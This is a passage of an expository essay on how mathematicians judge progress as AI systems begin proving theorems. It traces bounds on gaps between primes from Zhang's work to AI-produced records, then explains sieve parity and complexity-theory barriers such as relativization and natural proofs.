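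He mainly objected to ranking the aims. As in his old essay, he sees a spectrum of attitudes between the two. He worried that readers would take the letter to mean that only one end was right, and he did not want to tell a large share of mathematicians, himself included, that their temperament was wrong. He also feared a bitter division in the profession. He added that most signatories probably cared less about individual understanding than about mathematicians' collective understanding, so the disagreement may be smaller than it looks.

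Gowers disclosed that OpenAI had given him free, early access to its models but had never paid him. He also had reason to resent the technology. His Cambridge group had hoped to get computers to prove interesting theorems by studying how people prove them, and language models had succeeded without insights from that work.

He describes his own attitude as very similar to Tsimerman's. In May 2026 Tsimerman had written on X that many people enjoy mathematics mainly for the problem solving, and that many of them might not want to carry on if it disappears. Tsimerman expected AI to be better at mathematics than mathematicians within two years, and had stopped taking graduate students.

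Daniel Litt, whom Gowers considers one of the wisest commentators on mathematics and AI, says in *A beginning for mathematics* (2026) that mathematicians have no consensus on their goals and have used theorem proving as a stand-in for them. He argues that proving theorems cannot be the goal itself, because a computer could apply the rules of logic to the axioms forever with no regard to what the results meant. His own goals are to produce and understand good mathematics and to produce good mathematicians. Even if a machine answered the most pressing questions and explained its answers beautifully, that would not in itself give anyone an understanding of them. He therefore expects more need for human mathematicians, provided that people value human understanding.

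That reply will satisfy someone who solves problems in order to understand, but it offers much less to someone who, like Tsimerman, mostly wants to be the first to solve them.

Litt thinks it would be unwise for universities to now reward theory building, which AI systems arguably still do less well than people, because universities change much more slowly than the models improve. In an earlier talk, *The End of Mathematics* (2026), he called papers, theorems and solved conjectures "mispriced" as things to reward. If AI learns to build theories too, frameworks will also be "mispriced".

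## Partial results: the case of gaps between primes

Mathematicians who cannot prove a conjecture usually try to prove something weaker, such as a special case, a cruder bound, a conditional result or an "almost all" statement, which allows rare exceptions. Goldbach's conjecture, another of Landau's four problems, is that every even number greater than 2 is the sum of two primes. In the late 1930s three number theorists independently proved this for almost every even number. This means that the share of exceptions among the even numbers up to N shrinks to zero as N grows, though there could still be infinitely many of them.

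A theorem can be weaker than a conjecture without being a step towards proving it. Finding more twin primes, for example, does not bring anyone closer to proving that there are infinitely many. Work on gaps between primes is a good case for seeing what else experts look for in a partial result, because nearly every advance since 2005 has included a numerical bound, and experts have not given credit in proportion to how much the bound improved.

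Number theorists have weakened the twin prime conjecture in two main ways. In 1973 Chen Jingrun kept the difference of 2 but relaxed the requirement that both numbers be prime, proving that there are infinitely many primes p for which p + 2 is either prime or a product of two primes. The other way is to require two primes but allow a larger difference. Let H be the smallest gap that occurs infinitely often between consecutive primes, so that the twin prime conjecture is H = 2. Until 2013 nobody had proved that H is finite, meaning that at least one gap size occurs infinitely often.

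### Looking for two primes in a list

All the bounds on H come from the same strategy. Mathematicians fix a list of k whole numbers, h<sub>1</sub> < h<sub>2</sub> < … < h<sub>k</sub>, and look for values of n for which at least two of n + h<sub>1</sub>, …, n + h<sub>k</sub> are prime. If there are infinitely many such n, H is at most h<sub>k</sub> − h<sub>1</sub>, the span of the list.

For some lists, the numbers can't all be prime infinitely often. With 0, 2, 4, one of n, n + 2 and n + 4 is always a multiple of 3, so all three are prime only for 3, 5, 7. A list is admissible if no prime rules it out in this way, meaning that for every prime p the entries miss at least one of the possible remainders on division by p. The list 0, 2, 6 is admissible, since its entries are all even and none of them leaves remainder 1 on division by 3. Mathematicians expect that for every admissible list there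 are infinitely many n for which adding n to each entry gives only primes. For the list 0, 2, this is the twin prime conjecture. Requiring only two of the k sums to be prime is easier, and becomes more so as the list gets longer, but a longer list has a larger span.

This explains the odd-looking numbers. The shortest admissible list of 50 entries spans 246, so a proof that works for lists of 50 gives H ≤ 246. The shortest list of 49 spans 240, so the smallest improvement possible by shortening the list would lower the bound to 240.

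To find two primes in a list, number theorists use an averaging argument much like Erdős's with random colourings. They give each n between x and 2x a non-negative weight. If the weighted average number of primes in the list is more than 1, the list for some n must contain at least two, because a count of primes is a whole number. Equal weights fail because primes are too rare. Near 10<sup>1000</sup> only about one number in 2,300 is prime, so a list of 50 numbers contains about 0.02 primes on average. The weights must favour those n for which the entries have few small factors, and must be simple enough for mathematicians to calculate the average.

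### The obstacle at one half

How well the weights work depends on how evenly the primes are spread among remainders. For example, about a quarter of primes end in each of the digits 1, 3, 7 and 9, which are their remainders on division by 10. For any number q, the primes up to x should likewise be split almost equally among the remainders that share no prime factor with q. This is harder to prove when q is large compared with x, because each remainder then gets fewer primes. The primes have level of distribution θ if the largest errors in this equal split for each q up to x<sup>θ</sup>, added together, are small compared with the number of primes up to x.

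In 1965 Enrico Bombieri and A. I. Vinogradov independently proved that every θ below 1/2 works. For primes up to 10<sup>18</sup>, this means dividing by numbers up to roughly a billion. Their theorem allows large errors for a few values of q, but on average it is as strong as what the generalised Riemann hypothesis implies. Peter Elliott and Heini Halberstam conjectured in 1968 that every θ below 1 works.

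The weight of n depends on the divisors, up to some size R, of the entries in its list. Adding up the weights of the n that make a given entry prime involves pairs of these divisors, and so the remainders of primes on division by numbers as large as R<sup>2</sup>. A higher level of distribution therefore allows a larger R, which makes the weights better at picking out primes.

In 2005 Daniel Goldston, János Pintz and Cem Yıldırım found weights that nearly succeeded. For a list of k entries, and a whole number ℓ that one can choose freely, the average number of primes is about

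θ × k/(k + 2ℓ + 1) × (2ℓ + 1)/(ℓ + 1).

The second factor is always below 1 and the third below 2, so the average is always below 2θ, though it can get arbitrarily close. With θ = 1/2, the average never reaches 1. A list of 100,000 entries with ℓ = 100 gives 0.993. If θ were 0.51, the same list would give 1.013, and H would be finite.

Goldston, Pintz and Yıldırım still proved, with no assumption, that infinitely many consecutive primes are closer together than any given fraction of the average gap. This did not prove that H is finite, because the average gap near x is about log x, which grows without bound. If the Elliott–Halberstam conjecture holds, θ can be almost 1, and a list of seven with ℓ = 1 gives an average of almost 1.05. With some refinement, a list of six is enough, so H ≤ 16 under the conjecture. Their more useful conditional result was that any level above 1/2 would imply that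 H is finite, which made clear exactly what remained to be proved.

Yitang Zhang, then a little-known lecturer at the University of New Hampshire, supplied it in 2013. He got past 1/2 only for values of q that are products of small primes, which mathematicians call smooth numbers. These are easier to work with because they split into factors of nearly any size. For example, 30,030 is 2 × 3 × 5 × 7 × 11 × 13, which splits into 165 × 182, while its neighbour 30,029 is prime and does not split. According to Terence Tao, as summarised by 梦晨 (2026) in *陶哲轩：假如AI早来20年，张益唐还在刷盘子*, Zhang rediscovered an observation by Yoichi Motohashi and Pintz and combined it with older work by Bombieri, John Friedlander and Henryk Iwaniec that had gone out of fashion.

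Zhang got past 1/2 by only 1/584, so he needed a list of 3.5 million entries. He made little effort to keep its span small, and used primes between 3.5 million and 70 million. Such a list is automatically admissible, because no entry is a multiple of a prime below 3.5 million, and any larger prime has more remainders than the list has entries. This gave H ≤ 70,000,000.

Other people quickly announced smaller bounds. Tao thought that time pressure was making them cut corners in explaining and checking their work, and on 4 June 2013 he proposed that everyone work together in public, on blogs and a wiki, as the eighth in a series of collaborations called Polymath. Its members improved each part of Zhang's argument. They raised the excess over 1/2 from 1/584 to 7/300, reduced the number of entries needed for a given excess, and searched for shorter lists. Within about two months they had a list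 of 632 entries and the bound H ≤ 4,680.

### Maynard's criterion

In November 2013 James Maynard lowered the bound to 600 without using Zhang's theorem. The weights of Goldston, Pintz and Yıldırım depend on the divisors of the product of all the entries, but Maynard let the weight depend on the divisors of each entry separately. Tao found a similar method at about the same time.

With this change, the search for good weights becomes a problem in calculus. Each set of weights comes from a function F of k variables t<sub>1</sub>, …, t<sub>k</sub>, one for each entry. The variables are never negative and add up to at most 1. Let I(F) be the integral of F<sup>2</sup>, and let J(F) be the result of integrating F over its last variable, squaring, and integrating over the remaining variables. M<sub>k</sub> is the largest value that k × J(F)/I(F) can approach for symmetric F. The best average number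 of primes in the list is θM<sub>k</sub>/2. Since the Bombieri–Vinogradov theorem allows θ as close to 1/2 as one likes, Maynard's criterion is that if M<sub>k</sub> is greater than 4, every admissible list of k entries contains at least two primes for infinitely many n.

If F is constant, the ratio is 2k/(k + 1), which never reaches 2. The weights of 2005 correspond to powers of 1 − (t<sub>1</sub> + … + t<sub>k</sub>), for which the ratio stays below 4 however long the list is. If F can depend on the variables separately, and not only on their sum, the ratio can grow roughly like log k, so it eventually exceeds 4. Maynard showed that it exceeds 4 by k = 105, and the shortest admissible list of 105 entries spans 600.

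The table gives some of the best values that the Polymath group and Lewulis have calculated, and the average number of primes that follows from them.

| Entries in the list (k) | M<sub>k</sub> is at least | Average number of primes, proved | Average if Elliott–Halberstam holds | Shortest span |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.386 | 0.35 | 0.69 | 2 |
| 3 | 1.646 | 0.41 | 0.82 | 6 |
| 5 | 2.007 | 0.50 | 1.004 | 12 |
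| 50 | 3.937 | 0.98 | 1.97 | 246 |
| 54 | 4.007 | 1.002 | 2.004 | 270 |

Maynard also proved the conditional bound H ≤ 12. It comes from the row for five entries, where the average just passes 1 if the Elliott–Halberstam conjecture is true. The last row gives H ≤ 270 with no assumption.

By this criterion 50 entries are too few, whatever the choice of F, because M<sub>k</sub> is never more than k/(k − 1) × log k, which is 3.992 for k = 50. A second project, Polymath8b, which Maynard joined, avoided this limit by changing the criterion. Its members let the weights use slightly more divisors than the level of distribution properly allows, and dropped a part of the total that they could no longer calculate, which was safe because that part is never negative. Two weeks of computing then gave a ratio just above 4 for 50 entries, and in April 2014 the bound settled at 246.

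Polymath8b also proved that H ≤ 6 if a generalised version of the Elliott–Halberstam conjecture is true. In that case, at least two of the numbers n, n + 2 and n + 6 are prime for infinitely many n, so at least one of the gaps 2, 4 and 6 occurs infinitely often. An obstacle called the parity problem prevents the method from going further.

### Four records in four days

The bound of 246 stood for twelve years. Polymath8b had relied on the Bombieri–Vinogradov theorem alone, because Zhang's kind of estimate covers larger moduli but only smooth ones. The group had found that the loss from using only smooth moduli outweighed the gain from using larger ones when bounding gaps between two primes, though not when bounding the span of three or more.

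Stadlmann (2026), in *Bounded Gaps Between Primes*, found a way to use both. Her weights include all the divisors that the Bombieri–Vinogradov theorem allows, which go up to about x<sup>1/4</sup>, and some larger ones whose large prime factors do not make up too much of them. The product of a divisor of the first kind and one of the second can have a prime factor as large as x<sup>1/4</sup>. The existing estimates do not cover such numbers, so she had to prove versions with looser conditions. She then had to integrate polynomials in 49 variables exactly, which standard software could not do, so she reduced the integrals to multiplying very large matrices. Some of the calculations still took days.

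Stadlmann's bound was 240, the smallest possible improvement. She called it a proof of concept and thought the method could go further, since she had used polynomials of degree at most 21 and Polymath8b had used degrees up to 27. According to 梦晨, she worked for two years without AI, had already had a proof for months, and was still trying to strengthen it when she heard that OpenAI was about to announce a result. She posted her paper on 31 August 2026, saying she could not compete with a company's computing power.

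On the morning of 3 September the start-up Axiom announced a bound of 212, which its AI system had reached by building on Stadlmann's work. Anthropic followed with 188, and within hours OpenAI published 186. The abstract of OpenAI's paper credits the proof to its GPT-6 Astra model, according to 新智元's *张益唐孪生素数猜想，被GPT-6破新纪录* (2026). Weijie Su, the statistician at OpenAI who ran the work, described his role as an assistant's in an interview with 韩 (*孪生素数间隙刷新至186*, 2026). He had given a version of the model simple prompts, and on 15 August it had lowered the bound to 240. It then reached 188 fairly quickly, but the last step to 186 took the most work.

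The main new idea in OpenAI's proof concerns a difficulty that Stadlmann also met. Two divisors are combined into one number, which must still split into factors of convenient sizes. The model found conditions under which the small prime factors of one divisor make up for the large prime factors of the other, so the weights can use more divisors. Su and his colleagues have checked the main argument in Lean, assuming two known estimates and a set of numerical bounds that other programs checked.

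Su did not expect 186 to last. Several more preprints on the problem appeared in September, but 186 still seems to be the record as of early December 2026.

### Why 70 million counted for more than 186

| Date | Who | Bound on H | Entries in the list |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2005 | Goldston, Pintz and Yıldırım | 16, if Elliott–Halberstam holds | 6 |
| 2013 | Zhang | 70,000,000 | 3,500,000 |
| 2013 | Polymath8 | 4,680 | 632 |
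| 2013 | Maynard | 600 | 105 |
| 2013 | Maynard | 12, if Elliott–Halberstam holds | 5 |
| 2014 | Polymath8b | 246 | 50 |
| 2014 | Polymath8b | 6, if the generalised version holds | 3 |
| 31 August 2026 | Stadlmann | 240 | 49 |
| 3 September 2026 | Axiom | 212 | 45 |
| 3 September 2026 | Anthropic | 188 | 41 |
| 3 September 2026 | OpenAI | 186 | 40 |

Credit for this work has not followed the size of the numerical improvements. The Polymath8 group divided Zhang's bound by about 15,000 and Maynard divided theirs by less than eight, but Maynard received a Fields Medal largely for this line of work. The *Annals of Mathematics*, which many mathematicians consider the most prestigious journal, published the papers by Goldston, Pintz and Yıldırım, by Zhang and by Maynard, while the Polymath papers came out elsewhere. That is only rough evidence, since a large open collaboration may have its own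 reasons for choosing a journal. The American Mathematical Society's 2014 Cole Prize in number theory went to Zhang and also to Goldston, Pintz and Yıldırım, who had not proved any finite bound on H without an unproved assumption.

Su's explanation is that Zhang changed what people believed they could prove. Before him nobody could establish any fixed bound, and Su thinks this matters far more than the figure of 70 million. He says that 186 is not a major mathematical breakthrough. He considers it a real technical advance, but one that stays within the existing framework and makes no progress on the main obstacle to the twin prime conjecture. Su is not a number theorist, and he defers to specialists on the details of the proof. But he works for the company that announced the result, so he had an incentive to make more of it.

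The bounds are a poor guide to progress partly because they reflect both an idea and the work people put into exploiting it. Zhang's theorem gave a bound of 70 million with his own careless choice of list, and 4,680 after many people had worked on it for a couple of months. Stadlmann's method gave 240 on the computers she had, and she expected a better bound from larger ones. The size of a reduction also doesn't measure its difficulty. Going from 246 to 240 and going from 188 to 186 each meant removing one entry from the list.

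Maynard's result was valuable for three reasons besides its smaller bound. Its proof needed only a theorem from 1965, so it was much simpler than Zhang's. Because M<sub>k</sub> exceeds any given multiple of 4 if the list is long enough, Maynard could also prove that there are infinitely many clusters of three primes, or of any chosen number, within a fixed distance of one another. Other number theorists could use his sieve on different problems, and 梦晨 reports that it is now standard material in advanced courses.

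Difficulty does not explain the ranking either. The step from 188 to 186 was the hardest part of OpenAI's work, but Su did not think it made the result more important. Experts seem to have given the most credit to the steps that changed what others could do next. Even the 2005 paper fits, because it turned a vague hope of bounding H into the definite task of getting past one half, which Zhang carried out.

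On this view Stadlmann's 240 deserves more credit than its size suggests. A commentator on the social network Mathstodon, theHigherGeometer (2026), said her improvement was small because the technique was the novelty, and perhaps because of the rush to publish. But the case for ranking 240 above 186 is weaker than the case for ranking Zhang's result above both. Lewulis suggests that her innovations belong with Zhang's, as ways of using more of what is known about how the primes are distributed, and OpenAI's new conditions on divisors do much the same. OpenAI's model also reached 240 before she published. Tao praised her paper as an outstanding effort in the spirit of Polymath8b while criticising the race that followed. Few specialists have yet compared the two methods in public.

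Another possibility is that the value of a bound depends on how people reach it. Tao argued this with a thought experiment, described by 梦晨, in which today's AI companies exist in 2005. Within a month of Goldston, Pintz and Yıldırım's paper, the companies spend millions of dollars on computing and push the bound down to the low hundreds. Then they get stuck and move on to another benchmark. Hardly anyone has the time or wish to digest the proofs, so no properly written paper appears and nothing reaches the textbooks. Around 2010 one of the few mathematicians still in the field extracts something like Maynard's sieve from hundreds of pages of AI output, but keeps it secret because publishing would set off another race, and gives up two years later without having proved the twin prime conjecture. By 2013 Maynard is working on something else. The record in this story is about as good as the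 real one was in 2014, but mathematics has gained much less. Tao (2026) then proposed that the companies compete to be first to announce a new mathematical insight instead of a solution.

The story is invented, and in some ways the real events of 2026 have already gone better. OpenAI published a 38-page paper, and in October Annanay Kapila applied its methods, along with other ideas, to stretches that contain three or more primes. Lewulis reports that Kapila lowered the bound for three primes to 20,370. The best bound in 2025 had been 396,504, and Lewulis had lowered it to 31,140 by a different route, using language models to help find and check parts of the argument. But all of this work is still on clusters of primes. Maynard's sieve became standard because it solved other problems, and it is too early to know whether anything in OpenAI's proof will do the same.

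## Proofs that a method cannot work

A barrier result proves that no method in a precisely described class can reach a given target. One such result came from a limitation of sieves that Atle Selberg noticed around 1950. Because of this limitation, the Polymath8b group could not prove that gaps smaller than 6 between primes occur infinitely often, even assuming the generalised Elliott–Halberstam conjecture.

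For about two thousand years, geometers looked for a way to divide any angle into three equal parts with a compass and an unmarked ruler. In 1837 Pierre Wantzel proved that this is impossible for an angle of 60 degrees. His theorem is only about the tools, since anyone can construct a 20-degree angle with a ruler that has two marks on it. Similarly, a barrier result about a conjecture shows the limits of a method without settling the conjecture. The barrier against sieves leaves the twin prime conjecture open, and nearly all number theorists still believe it.

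A long record of failures is much weaker evidence than a barrier result. The computer scientist Bill Gasarch describes a recent case in *Reflections on the lower bound on Matrix Mult* (2026), on Computational Complexity, the blog he writes with Lance Fortnow. In October 2026 OpenAI showed how to multiply two n × n tables of numbers in about n<sup>2.25</sup> steps, where the school method takes about n<sup>3</sup>. Gasarch planned to believe that 2.25 was the best possible exponent if nobody improved it for a few weeks. It never occurred to him that anyone would prove it, but OpenAI did in November. In *AI, Math, the document-drop. Non-Tech Thoughts* (2026), he had also asked whether ten years of failure by AI systems would show that known techniques cannot solve a problem. He thought probably not, because the systems may never make every connection between the parts of mathematics, and the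 companies may stop trying.

### Odd and even numbers of prime factors

A sieve estimates how many primes a set contains using only the number of its members that are divisible by each integer up to some limit. Selberg found two very different sets for which these counts are almost the same.

Counting repeats, 10 has two prime factors and 12 = 2 × 2 × 3 has three. Up to a million, 499,735 whole numbers have an even number of prime factors and 500,265 have an odd number. Among the multiples of 10, the split is 49,856 even to 50,144 odd, and among the multiples of 1,000 it is 493 to 507. The split is also nearly equal for the multiples of any other number d, provided there are enough of them. This is because multiplying by d either keeps the parity of every number's prime factor count or changes it for every number, so the multiples of d up to x split as evenly as all the numbers up to x/d.

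But all 78,498 primes below a million are in the odd group, since a prime has exactly one prime factor. A sieve that uses only the divisor counts must give nearly the same estimate for both groups. Its lower bound must hold for the even group, which contains no primes, so that bound can't be more than about zero. Its upper bound must hold for the odd group, which has twice as many primes as a typical set of its size. Tao, in *Open question: The parity problem in sieve theory* (2007), describes sieves as superb at upper bounds for prime patterns and disappointing at lower bounds. Ford, in *Toward a theory of prime producing sieves* (2023), gives the exact form of this limit, which is that a set may contain no primes even when its divisor counts behave well for most divisors up to nearly x.

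For twin primes, the set to sieve consists of the numbers p + 2 with p prime. A sieve that works from divisor counts cannot rule out that every one of these has an even number of prime factors, although nobody believes this. Chen's theorem shows that p + 2 has at most two prime factors for infinitely many primes p, but his method can't determine whether it has one or two.

A rough count explains the limit of 6. For a sieve's purposes, each number in a list has an odd number of prime factors about half the time. In the list n, n + 2, the average count of numbers with this property is therefore 1. That average is consistent with exactly one of the two having the property every time, in which case they would never both be prime. In a list of three the average is 1.5, so for some n at least two must have the property together. The shortest admissible lists of three, such as 0, 2, 6, span 6. Su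 told 韩 that the obstacle is structural and that finer numerical optimisation should not be expected to remove it.

### Information that a sieve lacks

The parity problem restricts only methods that rely solely on divisor counts, so number theorists look for other information to add. In 1998 John Friedlander and Henryk Iwaniec published a proof that infinitely many primes have the form x<sup>2</sup> + y<sup>4</sup>, such as 41 = 5<sup>2</sup> + 2<sup>4</sup> and 97 = 9<sup>2</sup> + 2<sup>4</sup>. Numbers of this form are rare (there are on the order of N<sup>3/4</sup> of them up to N), which makes it harder to find primes among them.

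Friedlander and Iwaniec took the members of their set that are multiples of some number m, divided each by m, and gave the quotient a plus sign if it has an even number of prime factors and a minus sign if it has an odd number. In Selberg's even group, all the quotients for a given m get the same sign. Friedlander and Iwaniec proved that in their set the signs nearly cancel on average over m, so the set cannot be like Selberg's. This worked because x<sup>2</sup> + y<sup>4</sup> is the norm of x + y<sup>2</sup>i, which let them use the arithmetic of numbers of the form a + bi. Nobody has found comparable structure in the numbers p + 2.

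Number theorists can at least state what is missing from a proof of the twin prime conjecture. *Averages of diagonal Elliott-Halberstam problem twisted by Möbius function* (Cantarini, 2026) describes a conjecture that Ram Murty and Akshaa Vatwani made in 2017 about the Möbius function. This function is 0 for a number with a repeated prime factor, and otherwise +1 if the number of prime factors is even and −1 if it is odd. Murty and Vatwani conjectured that its values at p + 2, for primes p up to x, are spread evenly among the remainders of p on division by q. If this holds on average for q up to x raised to some power above 1/2, then it and the Bombieri–Vinogradov theorem together imply the twin prime conjecture.

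The Riemann hypothesis does not supply this information. It is equivalent to the statement that the difference in size between Selberg's two groups grows hardly faster than √x. At x = 1,000,000, the difference is 530 and √x is 1,000. Anthropic's proof of the generalised Riemann hypothesis in November 2026 therefore confirmed that the two groups are about as hard to tell apart as two random halves would be. The proof is also very hard to absorb. In *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, Tao (2026) ranked it last of three new results by how well mathematicians had digested them.

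The generalised hypothesis closed off one route to twin primes. Roger Heath-Brown proved in 1983 that if there were infinitely many Siegel zeros, a certain kind of exception to the hypothesis, there would be infinitely many twin primes. Tao's *Heath-Brown's theorem on prime twins and Siegel zeroes* (2015) and Friedlander and Iwaniec's *Exceptional zeros, sieve parity, Goldbach* discuss the link with parity. Roughly, a Siegel zero would make the Möbius function closely follow a repeating pattern of remainders, which would let a sieve detect parity. According to 新智元's *OpenAI破译数论百年悬案，揭开P≠NP重大线索！千禧年神题逼近了* (2026), an OpenAI model had already ruled out Siegel zeros in October with an eight-page proof, which Ben Green shortened to five pages. Heath-Brown's theorem is still correct, but nobody can use it to prove the twin prime conjecture.

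The new proof helps in another respect. *Landau's problems through ratios of L-functions* (2026) derives results on prime pairs from the Riemann hypothesis and a "ratios" hypothesis, which predicts the average of two zeta values multiplied together and divided by two others. Only the ratios hypothesis is now unproved. Dividing by the zeta function brings in the Möbius function, so the ratios hypothesis carries information about parity that divisor counts lack. *The Hardy-Littlewood asymptotic for prime pairs of fixed even difference* (2026) derives the expected count of prime pairs from a ratios hypothesis alone.

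### P versus NP with an oracle

The most studied barriers concern the question of whether P equals NP, which has been open since 1971. P is the class of problems that a computer can solve in polynomial time, meaning that the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the size of the input. NP is the class of problems for which a computer can check a proposed solution in polynomial time. Fortnow's *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (Computational Complexity, 2026) gives the example of finding 300 Facebook users who are all friends with one another. A computer can check a proposed group by looking up 44,850 pairs, but nobody knows a way to find such a group that is significantly faster than trying them all. Most researchers think P and NP are different.

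To prove that P ≠ NP, one has to show that some NP problem has no fast algorithm. Alan Turing used a technique called diagonalization to rule out all algorithms at once. One goes through the algorithms in turn, simulates each on some input, and defines a problem whose correct answer on that input is the opposite of the algorithm's. Complexity theorists used this technique to prove that computers can solve more problems when they have more time.

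In 1975 Theodore Baker, John Gill and Robert Solovay showed why diagonalization alone cannot settle P versus NP. They used oracles, imaginary devices that answer any question of one fixed kind in a single step. If every computer has the same oracle, a diagonal argument still works, because a machine simulating another can pass that machine's questions to the oracle. A proof "relativizes" if it remains valid whatever oracle the computers share.

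Baker, Gill and Solovay found an oracle that makes P and NP equal and another that makes them different. The first is an oracle for the hardest problems in PSPACE, the class of problems a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory. Trying every possible solution takes a long time but little memory, so with this oracle a computer can find a solution as easily as it can check one.

Baker, Gill and Solovay made P and NP different by using an oracle with a secret list of strings of 0s and 1s. An algorithm can query the oracle to find out whether a particular string is on the list, and the problem is to decide whether the list has any string of length 100, say. Anyone who knows such a string can confirm it with one query. Without that hint, an algorithm with time for a million queries can check only a tiny fraction of the roughly 10<sup>30</sup> strings. They built the list by running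 each fast algorithm at a different length and answering no to all its queries. If the algorithm's answer was that the list had no string of that length, they added one it had not queried. If its answer was that there was one, they added nothing. Every fast algorithm is therefore wrong at least once.

No relativizing proof can settle whether P = NP, because such a proof would remain valid when every algorithm is given the same oracle. With the PSPACE oracle, P = NP, so no relativizing proof can show that P ≠ NP. With the secret list as the oracle, P ≠ NP, so no relativizing proof can show that P = NP.

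### Using the formula itself

Relativizing proofs use only an algorithm's inputs and outputs, not its internal workings. Around 1990 complexity theorists used those internal workings to prove a major theorem, IP = PSPACE, which states that the problems with interactive proofs are exactly those in PSPACE. In an interactive proof, a verifier with limited time and a source of random numbers questions a prover who has unlimited computing power but may lie.

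The main trick is to turn logic into algebra. The formula "x or y" becomes the polynomial x + y − xy, which is 1 when the formula is true and 0 when it is false. Suppose a prover claims that three of the four combinations of true and false make the formula true. Adding the polynomial's values at y = 0 and y = 1 gives x + 1, which the prover sends to the verifier. The verifier checks that the values of x + 1 at x = 0 and x = 1 add up to 3. Then the verifier picks a random x, say 7, and computes the sum over y directly from the formula, which gives 7 + 1 = 8 and agrees with x + 1. A prover who claimed four combinations would have to send something else, such as 2x + 1, which is 15 at x = 7. Two different straight lines meet at no more than one point, so a random x almost certainly reveals the false claim. With 100 variables, the verifier handles one variable at a time and never has to add up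 2<sup>100</sup> cases.

This argument turns a formula into a polynomial, and an oracle does not come with a formula. In 1988 Fortnow and Michael Sipser built an oracle with which some problems of confirming that no solution exists have no interactive proof. Soon afterwards Carsten Lund, Fortnow, Howard Karloff and Noam Nisan found interactive proofs for all such problems without an oracle, and Adi Shamir extended the method to PSPACE. Fortnow (2026), in *Open No More*, reports a stronger result by Adam Bouland and four colleagues, an oracle with which quantum computers can quickly solve a problem that has no interactive proof. Without an oracle, every problem that quantum computers can solve quickly has one.

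In 2008 Scott Aaronson and Avi Wigderson showed that combining diagonalization with this algebra is not enough to settle P versus NP either, a barrier they called algebrization. They gave one of the two classes being compared a stronger oracle, which also returns the values of a low-degree polynomial that matches the original oracle at 0s and 1s. IP = PSPACE remains true in this setting, but the answer to P versus NP depends on the oracle. The PSPACE oracle still makes P and NP equal, because a computer with polynomial memory can evaluate the polynomial as well. The secret list still separates them, because a polynomial can be zero everywhere an algorithm has asked about and non-zero at a string it missed.

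### Natural proofs

Other researchers tried to prove P ≠ NP by studying circuits, which are networks of AND, OR and NOT gates. A polynomial-time algorithm can be converted into a circuit of polynomial size for each input length, so it would be enough to find one NP problem that needs larger circuits. In the 1980s they proved such results for restricted circuits, such as those with only a few layers, but could not extend them to general circuits.

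Alexander Razborov and Steven Rudich gave a reason in 1994. They noticed that nearly all the successful proofs had the same shape. Each used a property that no function with small circuits has, and showed that the target function has it. The property was common, meaning that a function chosen at random had a reasonable chance of having it. It was also easy to test, in time polynomial in the length of the function's full table of values, which has 1,048,576 rows for 20 inputs. They called such proofs natural.

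Cryptographers rely on pseudorandom functions, which small circuits can compute but no feasible test can tell from random functions. A natural proof would provide such a test, since random functions would often have the property the proof uses and pseudorandom functions never would. So if strong enough pseudorandom functions exist, no natural proof can show that an NP problem needs circuits of more than polynomial size.

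This barrier depends on an unproved assumption that itself implies P ≠ NP. If the assumption is false, natural proofs may work. In the autumn of 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic refuted a related belief, the Exponential Time Hypothesis, that the time needed to solve logical formulas grows exponentially with the number of variables. Razborov and Rudich assume less hardness than that, so the refutation does not by itself remove their barrier. Their barrier also does not restrict a proof that P = NP, which might consist of a clever algorithm. 新智元 reports that some researchers think an AI system would be more likely to find such an algorithm than a proof that none exists.

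### Two circuit bounds that got through

In 2010 Ryan Williams avoided all three barriers in proving that some problem in NEXP, the class of problems whose solutions a computer can check in exponential time, has no ACC circuits of polynomial size. ACC circuits have a fixed number of layers and may also include gates that test whether the number of true inputs is divisible by some fixed number.

Williams began with an algorithm that decides whether any input makes a given ACC circuit output "true", slightly faster than trying every input. He then supposed that every NEXP problem had small ACC circuits. By earlier work, the enormous solutions to these problems could then also be described by small circuits. A computer could guess such a description and check it with the fast algorithm, saving time on every problem in the class. But an old theorem, proved by diagonalization, rules out such a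 saving for some of these problems, so they cannot all have small ACC circuits.

The proof does not relativize or algebrize, because its algorithm exploits the structure of ACC circuits. It is not natural, because the diagonal argument produces one particular hard problem rather than a property that many functions share. NEXP is far larger than NP, so the bound is still far from proving P ≠ NP.

The second bound dates from 23 November 2026, when Anthropic and then OpenAI proved that VP ≠ VNP, an algebraic relative of P ≠ NP that Leslie Valiant proposed in the 1970s. It concerns two ways of combining the entries of a square table of numbers. For a table with rows a, b and c, d, the determinant is ad − bc and the permanent is ad + bc. Larger tables have many more terms, but computers can still calculate the determinant quickly by a sequence of additions and multiplications. The theorem shows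 that no such sequence of polynomial length gives the permanent. Computational Complexity's *VP ≠ VNP* (2026) describes how Anthropic's proof splits into two cases and settles one by diagonalization. Aaronson (2026), in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*, thinks the diagonal step should get the proof past the natural proofs barrier. He expects that it also avoids an algebraic version of relativization but cannot yet explain how.

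Fortnow had long regarded VP ≠ VNP as a major step, but he does not think the technique can handle ordinary computation. A computer using random numbers can quickly test whether an algebraic circuit always gives zero. The corresponding question for Boolean circuits, whether any input gives "true", is as hard as any NP problem even for circuits with only two layers. Algebraic circuits may therefore be much weaker than Boolean ones. OpenAI's October results also included a better bound for three-layer circuits, according to 新智元, but nothing for general ones.

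### Whether a barrier is progress

Complexity theorists give credit for barriers. Razborov and Rudich won the 2007 Gödel Prize, the field's best-known award for a paper, for proving one, and Williams won it in 2024 for his circuit lower bound. Both prizes went to work that left P versus NP open.

A barrier counts as progress partly because it changes which ideas people take seriously. A specialist who receives a supposed proof that P ≠ NP can ask which step would fail with the PSPACE oracle, and if none would, the proof must be wrong. Aaronson similarly asked where the new ingredient was in the proof that VP ≠ VNP within a day of its release, even though a program had already checked it. Barriers can also suggest what kind of ingredient to look for, as the parity problem does when it points number theorists to the Möbius function. For P versus NP, however, the barriers rule out familiar methods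 but offer little help in finding others.

Such proofs also make it possible to judge large efforts that have no answer yet. *117 Agents, 457 Checked Lemmas and No Answer Yet* (Maier, 2026) describes a public project in which AI agents work on P versus NP and every claim must pass a check in Lean. After about twenty hours it had 457 checked lemmas. Maier explains that none of this is evidence that an answer is closer. The known barriers help explain why, because correct lemmas that all relativize cannot add up to a proof, however many there are.

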